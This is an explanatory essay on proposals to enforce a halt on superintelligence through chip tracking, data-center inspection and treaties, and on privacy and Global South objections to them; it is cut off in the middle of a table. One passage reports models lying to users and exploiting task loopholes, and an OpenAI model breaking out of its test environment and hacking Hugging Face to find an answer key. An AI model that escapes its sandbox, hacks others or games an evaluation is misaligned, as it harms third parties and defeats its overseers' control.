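# Civil-liberties and Global South objections to halting superintelligence through security controls

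## What a security-enforced halt on superintelligence is

A security-enforced halt is a binding ban or long moratorium on building superintelligent AI, which governments would enforce with tools from national security and arms control. These include chip tracking, data center inspections, export controls, sanctions and, in some proposals, sabotage or force. No government has adopted such a halt, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several versions, some based on a treaty led by the United States and China. Critics argue that the regime would extend state surveillance, preserve current control of computing power and leave most countries without a say.

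### Basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Writers agree on this basic definition but differ on details that would determine what a law forbids. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from October 2025, concerns systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by American legislators Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold and would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, says leading systems had already reached expert level on standardized tests in law, chemistry and other subjects, although they failed at some basic tasks. A strict reading of the bill could therefore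 cover AI well short of what the petition's signers had in mind.

Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the output is wrong. Those connection strengths are the model's weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both training and inference need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers.

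Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer may rebut the presumption. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. One H100 running at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach the European threshold, so developers link thousands of chips together.

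Thresholds of this kind have a known gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the European nor the American rule attaches any duty to inference. A developer can stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing or expanding an existing one, or using a lot of compute at inference. This gap matters more now because recent capability gains have come increasingly from work after the main training run and from longer computation per answer.

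An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such models with large benefits, especially for people with few resources, but lists several drawbacks: developers cannot recall them, users can remove safeguards more easily, and nobody can monitor their use on private machines. Some now run on consumer hardware. A halt could stop the training of new models, but people could still run the ones they had already downloaded.

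### Why enforcement proposals fasten on chips

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and send anywhere. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the standard argument for regulating AI through compute on that difference, and gives four reasons why compute is a practical point of control. Large training runs are detectable because they take thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a state can keep them from a particular user. Compute is quantifiable, so a rule can set an exact limit. And only a handful of companies control several key steps in chipmaking.

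The last of these is supported by the firmest numbers. The research group Epoch AI tracks sales of flagship AI chips designed by six firms: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia held about 70% of the market in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Most of these designers own no advanced factories and send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reported that TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

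Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used one index to measure concentration across the whole supply chain. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A pure monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Layer of the AI supply chain | Index |
|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |
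| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |

The packaging figure follows from one firm doing close to 90% of the work, since 90 squared is 8,100. Planners of a halt are drawn to hardware because of the contrast down the table. A regulator would have to deal with a dozen providers to control models, but could begin with two or three companies to control new chips.

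A state that controls such a bottleneck can deny others access to it and gather information from whatever passes through it. Akimitsu takes this distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who in 2019 described the two powers as the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. Poorer countries have most to fear from being denied access, and civil libertarians from the information gathering. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged both dangers in their own proposal, listing threats to personal privacy and the centralization of power among its risks, and recommended leaving small-scale computing out of any controls.

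How widely inspectors would have to search depends on how many chips a dangerous training run needs. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that states could find every relevant data center as long as cutting-edge training takes more than 100,000 chips. A site of that size draws as much power as a small city, and satellites can see it. Better algorithms lower the number of chips needed, which is partly why the supplement calls for a halt soon. It concedes that plans for a later halt would restrict personal freedom more.

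### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

The first widely signed call to stop was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk. It asked AI laboratories only to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The letter presented the pause as time for society to adapt. Later that year, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for a pause.

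The October 2025 statement went much further. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Unlike the 2023 limit, the prohibition has no end date and could last for decades. The statement has since gathered 71,390 signatures. Among the early signers, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates, along with religious leaders and political figures from left and right.

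The statement names no means of enforcement, such as treaties, inspectors or chip controls, and does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. Signers could have had in mind anything from a national licensing law to an arms-control regime, which may help explain why such a mixed group agreed on it. The same vagueness limits what the institute's polling can show. The commentator Zvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed and 5% favored the status quo, but people who favor a prohibition do not necessarily accept chip tracking or sanctions.

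By September 2026, the subject had reached heads of government. In the opening week of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *Statement*, by the Future of Life Institute's president, Aguirre (2026), responded to the Assembly's opening week.

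### Securitization

In international relations theory, securitization is the process by which an issue leaves ordinary politics and becomes a matter for emergency powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes it. The process has four parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, declares that something faces a threat to its survival. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is often a state but can be an economy, a culture or an ecosystem. An audience, which may be the public or an elite, must accept the claim. If it does, exceptional measures follow that the audience would not have tolerated under normal rules. Until the audience accepts the claim, the declaration is only what the book calls a securitizing move.

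Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet most societies accept road deaths as normal and have responded to terrorism with mass surveillance and war. Securitization theory explains this difference by what leaders declared and what audiences accepted, and leaves open whether a given threat is real. Some critics of the 1998 framework argue that governments should securitize climate change because nothing less would mobilize the resources. A supporter of a halt can make the same argument for superintelligence.

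The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) fits this model closely. The actors are four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and they hold no public office. Their referent object is the human species. The audience they most need to persuade is the governments of the United States and China. Their exceptional measures include using intelligence agencies to locate chips, legal bans on some kinds of research, sanctions on states that refuse to join and, if necessary, the disruption of forbidden projects. They openly argue that superintelligence is an exception, writing that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies." They accept that their plan opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course opens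 more.

So far, no audience has accepted this move. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not exist, and Trump's speech at the UN suggests the same. The theory is also an imperfect fit because a treaty with written limits is more lawful than the emergency decrees that critics of state power who use the theory usually have in mind.

Trump's position is closer to a rival securitization than to a rejection of securitization. He told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which treats the nation as the thing to protect and a foreign lead as the threat. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay disputing former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead in AI, applies the scholar Nathan Sears's distinction between securing a nation and securing humanity. Appeals to humanity tend to favor mutual restraint. In Sears's historical cases, joint efforts against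 a common danger tended to fail once states treated it as a matter of national security. A security-enforced halt combines the two approaches, because it invokes humanity's survival but gives much of the work to national security agencies. Supporters and critics disagree, among other things, about whether those agencies would keep to the wider purpose.

### Bans, pauses, slowdowns and product rules

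"Stopping AI" can mean several different policies. A ban forbids an activity outright, either permanently or until stated conditions hold, as in the October 2025 statement. A pause stops work for a set time or until rules are ready. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a level they have long since passed, until someone can guarantee that such systems are safe. A monitored slowdown lets development continue at a restrained pace under outside checks. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a slowdown of this kind that would put off superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its authors' view that people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

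Ordinary product regulation sets conditions on making or selling a product, such as tests, licenses and liability for harm, and lets a company proceed once it has met them. European law, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, whereas PauseAI's proposal would prohibit anyone from training a general system above that threshold without a guarantee of safety.

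Real proposals mix the types. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require that department's approval before public release. In his response to the UN speeches, Aguirre asked every country for licensing and liability, which are product rules, and also for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

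How long a halt lasts is separate from how governments enforce it. The American bill would impose a ban, mainly through domestic law under a civilian department, and would leave diplomats to pursue international agreements. PauseAI wants a pause rather than a ban, but with far more extensive enforcement: a treaty that every UN member signs, an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, chip tracking, and inspections of data centers and chip factories. It argues that no country or company will give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on. The objections to security enforcement apply to measures like these, and a person can raise these objections while favoring strict rules or even a ban.

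### The three groups of objectors

Civil-liberties objectors, many of them libertarian, industry and internet-governance writers, argue that a state with the power to monitor chips and data centers will also gain the power to watch the people who use them. Global South objectors write from or on behalf of the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia that have little control over the AI supply chain. They argue that security controls on AI would deepen these countries' dependence on foreign infrastructure and rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions on open models carry the same risk. AI-ethics critics, who put present harms and corporate power first, distrust the framing of AI as an extinction risk, and Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shifting power and locking in political choices.

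## The case for an enforced halt and how it would work

Supporters of an enforced halt argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and that no country can stop the race to build one by dropping out. The most detailed such plan is the agreement Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in November 2025. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, starts from similar fears but would let development continue under inspection.

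### Danger and mutual distrust

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues think developers will not solve it before they build superintelligence. Training produces a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a more serious case, in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key.

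Such cases are good evidence that developers lack full control of today's systems, but much weaker evidence that a far more capable system would wipe out humanity. Supporters rely mostly on theory and expert opinion for that second claim. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The argument for a halt does not depend on a higher figure. Nuclear regulators already demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

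Many people reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Zvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that this was the "strongest and loudest objection" to Plan A. People who hold this view have even less reason to accept MIRI's stricter plan.

Even if the danger is real, a country gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that bound only the United States and China might gain a couple of years. Each competitor may want the race to end but still lose if it alone drops out. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him.

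Promises would not fix this, because each government would have a motive to cheat and would know that the other had one too. If countries only volunteered their chips for monitoring, Scher and colleagues expect that the Chinese and American governments would each assume the other was hiding some. Software checks would not be enough either, because an owner could decline to install the update that contained them, and inspectors could do nothing about it without knowing where the chips were. Scher and colleagues conclude that verification has to begin with finding the hardware and sending people to look at it.

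This argument from distrust applies to any limit that a rival would gain from breaking, including a slowdown, and Plan A relies on it too. It explains why an agreement would need physical checks, but it doesn't show whether governments would accept them.

### Who would run the MIRI agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or with leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the rules so that the coalition can respond quickly, and they acknowledge that decision-making would reflect the existing distribution of power. They expect most other countries to join once they understand the risk. The coalition could also offer countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or impose sanctions on those that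 did not join.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give other countries more formal power. Its council has 15 seats. Five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the treaty's members elect the other ten with an equitable spread across regions. Each seat has one vote, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection (an inspection of a site where a party suspects cheating), so the elected members could, on paper, outvote the great powers.

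A new International Superintelligence Agency would do the daily work. Its director-general could tighten the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The choice between the two councils matters a great deal for countries outside the chip supply chain, and the November 2025 agreement has the narrower one.

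### Compute thresholds and the 16-chip rule

The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the training compute at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Two existing models would exceed it, by the estimates Scher and colleagues use: the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities.

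The treaty draft on the book's site also limits post-training, meaning any further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP. This would close part of the gap that *Beyond Training* found in European and American rules.

Developers might not report a run, so the agreement would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The treaty draft counts chips as a single cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work together on one task. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would be over the limit.

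Sixteen unmonitored chips would need about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they could manage 1.6 × 10¹⁶ at full speed. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, and at 40% use the rate falls to 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, the run would take about 156 million seconds.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI agreement | Time on 16 H100s at 40% use |
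|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Less than 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

The owner of a small private cluster could therefore complete an unapproved medium-sized run in under three weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited scale. However, a hundred such clusters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they could work together without losing speed, so the treaty draft forbids owners to network small stockpiles into a larger cluster or to move chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

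The draft would also require developers seeking approval to hand over all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and to give agency staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the training run could go ahead, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked, subject to appeal. Its staff could request copies of the model at any stage and could order a pause if they saw worrying abilities.

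### Finding and inspecting chips

Governments would first have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies work together to find them, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The treaty draft also lets countries use satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any of these facilities from an airport with scheduled international flights within 12 hours.

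Scher and colleagues want existing chips tracked as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Tracking only new chips would be easier, and these will soon outnumber the existing stock, but a hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model stays just as useful to its owner however many chips others buy.

Inspectors would also follow new chips through production. The commentary in *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies proposes tighter control of chipmaking equipment than of chips. Members could normally expect approval to buy chips from one another, but could not presume approval for equipment. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that built its own chip factories while a member could leave the treaty and keep making more.

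Once the chips are in monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether they are running existing models or training new ones. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which engineers still have to develop, would later reduce the need for inspections and allow more uses. Whether such checks can avoid exposing users' activity is a separate technical question.

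### Limits on research

Compute limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

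A single invention can also produce several years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, close to two years of improvement at the usual rate. A method from outside deep learning (the current approach, based on large neural networks) might need far less still.

For these reasons, the agreement would restrict research. The list in *Article VIII* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes better methods for making frontier models, ways to train on scattered or consumer hardware, AI approaches beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restrictions narrow and would exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars. Even so, the list covers much ordinary work in machine learning and chip engineering, because it includes anything that makes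 frontier AI more efficient to develop or use.

Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would look for violations by interviewing these researchers, running whistleblower programs and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that limiting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no way to hold back superintelligence by controlling hardware alone.

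### States outside the agreement

A country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Under the treaty draft, only members could own or operate, without supervision, chips that might lead to superintelligence. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, Scher and colleagues propose that coalition members start with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project. The notes to the treaty draft compare the creation of a single superintelligence by an outsider to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

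The draft treaty also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. For example, a country that wanted to train a general model for its own languages using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need an exemption approved by two thirds of the council. Without one, the project would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. Governments could lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success spanning several years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They list several drawbacks of waiting, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, losses for industry and the risk that inspections leak secrets. They think the risk of authoritarian rule is greater on the present course than under a halt, because between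 one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence and a halt would give societies time to prevent that.

They also admit that the agreement could fail if leaders suspected a covert project elsewhere and decided that abandoning the halt was the smaller risk. They propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, because governments are not ready to sign it.

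### AI 2040 Plan A

Plan A has six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in the late 2020s. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Most of the deal's mechanisms resemble MIRI's, but MIRI wants to stop general AI from becoming more capable, while Plan A would let it improve up to an agreed ceiling.

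*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, describes a deal that begins with a short worldwide pause on new training runs, during which each country declares its computing infrastructure. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander describes how the rules would work. He wrote parts of the scenario, but the essay gives his own views. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to registered data centers. Each side could send auditors to the other's sites, and monitoring equipment would show what the chips were doing. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop.

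*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains one way to build such equipment. Network taps would record the data passing between machines as evidence of what the chips had done. Inspectors would examine random samples of those records on computers with no outside connection. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in the summary of a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and said it might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

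In the early 2030s the two countries would begin raising the capability ceiling together. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models. Around the mid-2030s everyone would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, and researchers would use these systems to work on alignment. Growth would still be very fast despite the slowdown. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a cap that lets the production of robots and compute grow fourfold each year, with an American allowance in 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037.

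The MIRI agreement would restrict work on better algorithms, while Plan A would require companies to publish theirs. Kokotajlo argues that openness would help safety researchers, let outsiders spot dangerous practices and allow other companies and countries to catch up. He would keep customers' conversations private, though critics dispute whether the plan protects privacy well enough. In an online discussion of the scenario, a critic asked the AI Futures Project to also restrict researchers' exchange of ideas. A co-author replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to them if political support appeared and someone found a way to reduce that harm.

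Plan A would keep the weights of advanced systems in guarded data centers, with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Anyone could read the published algorithms that developers had used to make new frontier models, but the models could not be open-weight.

The plan is also meant to make progress reversible. Compute would keep growing during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo expects that if the deal broke down, the race might restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He therefore wants the parties to destroy the data centers built under the agreement if the agreement collapses. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would make data centers deliberately vulnerable by putting Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, an arrangement the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

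Friedman thinks this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, but these data centers would be easy targets, so a government might attack or seize them early or destroy them during a false alarm. The researcher Tom Davidson objects to the stockpile itself. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, reports his criticism that so much restrained compute would be "dry tinder" for a sudden race. The team replies that a version of the plan could limit compute more and algorithms less, which would also make it easier to enforce.

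### The plan's own odds

Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Rodriguez and Cox's figure of about 99% is the share of AI-relevant compute in data centers large enough for countries to declare, not the share of chips governments could trace. Both figures are modeling estimates, since nobody has carried out such a search, and the AI Futures team calls its work on covert projects a current best guess.

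The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, while Friedman reports individual authors' estimates of 3% to 15%. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo changed his estimate soon after publication, which may explain some of the difference.

The agreement might not last even if governments adopted it. Friedman cites a roughly 48% chance, from the project's own analysis, that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% annually, and the agreement would have about one chance in seven of surviving for thirty years. Combining the 48% with the range from Rodriguez and Cox gives a roughly 3% to 10% chance that governments adopt Plan A and keep it working for a decade. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe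 even if governments adopt the plan. He likens it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but considers every alternative worse.

Friedman doubts that better monitoring would improve these odds much. Inspectors can catch a country breaking a rule without giving it a reason to keep accepting that rule as the balance of power changes. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is behind schedule. His point about bargaining also applies to the MIRI agreement, which would end the American lead too.

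### Slowdown or complete shutdown

The AI Futures Project considered a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, and kept it in the scenario as an option. One author wrote in the online discussion that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

According to Alexander, the main reason for preferring a slowdown is that international agreements tend to be short-lived. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed before anyone had solved alignment, the race would resume. Better hardware and algorithms would also make cheating easier over time, until a university-sized computer could train a dangerous system and no government could be sure that its rivals were not hiding one. Stopping that progress completely might require what Alexander calls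 "authoritarian-seeming" measures. He also worries that a long delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent.

Researchers also disagree about who should do alignment research during a halt. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in a decade, but he thinks a billion honest AI researchers of human ability, working a hundred times faster than people, might do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues would not take that chance, because early systems of that kind might fail at the task or mislead the people relying on them, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. A shutdown gives up the most promising tool for ending the danger if expert-level AI can do trustworthy alignment work, but Plan A acknowledges that the systems it would spend years building may not be trustworthy.

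MIRI's president, Nate Soares, belongs to the more cautious camp. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the treaty draft on the book's site calls for a full stop. Its notes consider smaller steps that would let AI research continue but keep open the option of shutting it down later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against this because "the situation is already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's researchers are nevertheless preparing proposals for governments that prefer to start with smaller steps.

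In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for an option to pause. This would not commit anyone to stopping, but it would still need some of the same verification, because a company or country that paused would want proof that its rivals had stopped too.

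## The objection that monitoring data centers builds a surveillance state

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that humanity may need to accept mass surveillance to survive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys any civilization that discovers it. His main example is "easy nukes". If physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear weapon at home from common materials, a few murderous people could have destroyed the world's cities, and police who act only after a crime would have been little help.

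Bostrom's remedy for such a world is a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would respond when it flagged something suspicious. He stopped short of recommending this. He warned that a despot could use such a system to stay in power, and that building one only for emergencies would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

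His argument supports watching everyone only where a single person could cause the catastrophe. For dangers that come from rivalry between powerful states, he proposes stronger global governance. Frontier AI currently requires many thousands of chips, so governments could monitor data centers without monitoring individuals. If better algorithms let a hobbyist build superintelligence, the situation would resemble easy nukes, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware.

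Critics of Plan A reply that monitoring data centers may amount to watching everyone, because so much of life will pass through them. Their case is much stronger against reading AI conversations than against tracking chips.

### Tracking chips

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, made a very broad form of the objection in June 2026, a month before Plan A came out. It was responding to Anthropic's call for an option to pause. The group argues that a moratorium would need every government and computer firm to take part, that rival states would not open their best technology to each other's inspectors, and that nobody could force a large state to comply. It says a pause that worked would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide", meaning information and communication technology in general.

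The group also distrusts the agencies that would do the monitoring. A U.S. executive order issued two days before Anthropic's call set up a voluntary program in which developers give the government confidential access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release to other partners. The group considers advance review by security agencies a serious step, and points out that the U.S. government once classified encryption as a weapon.

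Scott Alexander answers this kind of objection in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. He compares these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies also register, accept inspections and guard their stock, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people never notice the system. He argues that chip rules should be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them.

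Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The 95th percentile figure came from a chip expert he consulted, while his own estimate was the 75th.

The comparison with medicines works well for factories but is less reassuring about individuals, because the system also tracks patients. Alexander mentions that pharmacies record each sale of these drugs in a database that every doctor in the state can search. Chip controls would intrude less on individuals, since nearly all the buyers are companies.

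Alexander's choice of drug also matters, because Xanax has a legal supply, which gives people less reason to evade the rules. He himself writes that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and powerful cartels. Plan A would keep a legal supply of chips and new models, but a full halt would forbid something that companies and governments badly want, so enforcing it could look more like the drug war.

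Critics also worry about ordinary devices. Alexander replies that nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips.

This answer holds only for a limited time. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments under Plan A would cap sales and let firms trade permits, require manufacturers to redesign their chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, though an AI-driven boom could make that happen sooner. He thinks redesign is more likely than the alternative, a tax on buyers.

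Alexander also points out that the Trump administration adopted several comparable rules in January 2026. Chipmakers have to verify their customers' identities, make sure those customers verify their own customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory for performance tests. He says none of the people who called Plan A a threat to freedom seem to have objected to these rules. The critics may be inconsistent, but they could still be right about Plan A, which goes further.

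On the evidence so far, the Internet Governance Project's warning about computing in general is too broad for the next few years, though it could become more accurate as consumer hardware improves. Chip tracking would burden companies, and MIRI's 16-chip limit would also affect universities and small firms. But a government would mostly learn where machines are. Even redesigned consumer chips would restrict what owners could do with their devices without reporting on the owners. Chip tracking may be bad policy for other reasons, but it isn't mass surveillance by itself.

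### Reading what people send to AI

The writer 1a3orn likes parts of Plan A, including its call to make AI training public, but objects on privacy grounds to its monitoring of inference in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. Plan A would put taps on data center cables, and it predicts that almost the whole economy will run on AI. Someone starting a business, designing a product or running for office would plan it with a model, so a government that could read inference could read most of what mattered in people's lives. 1a3orn compares this to giving the state physical access to every file on everyone's computer.

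Plan A's main safeguard is zero data retention, under which an AI provider keeps no record of what users send or receive. By 1a3orn's account, the plan caps the computing power that can run under this rule worldwide:

| Guarantee to users | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | about 0.0001% |
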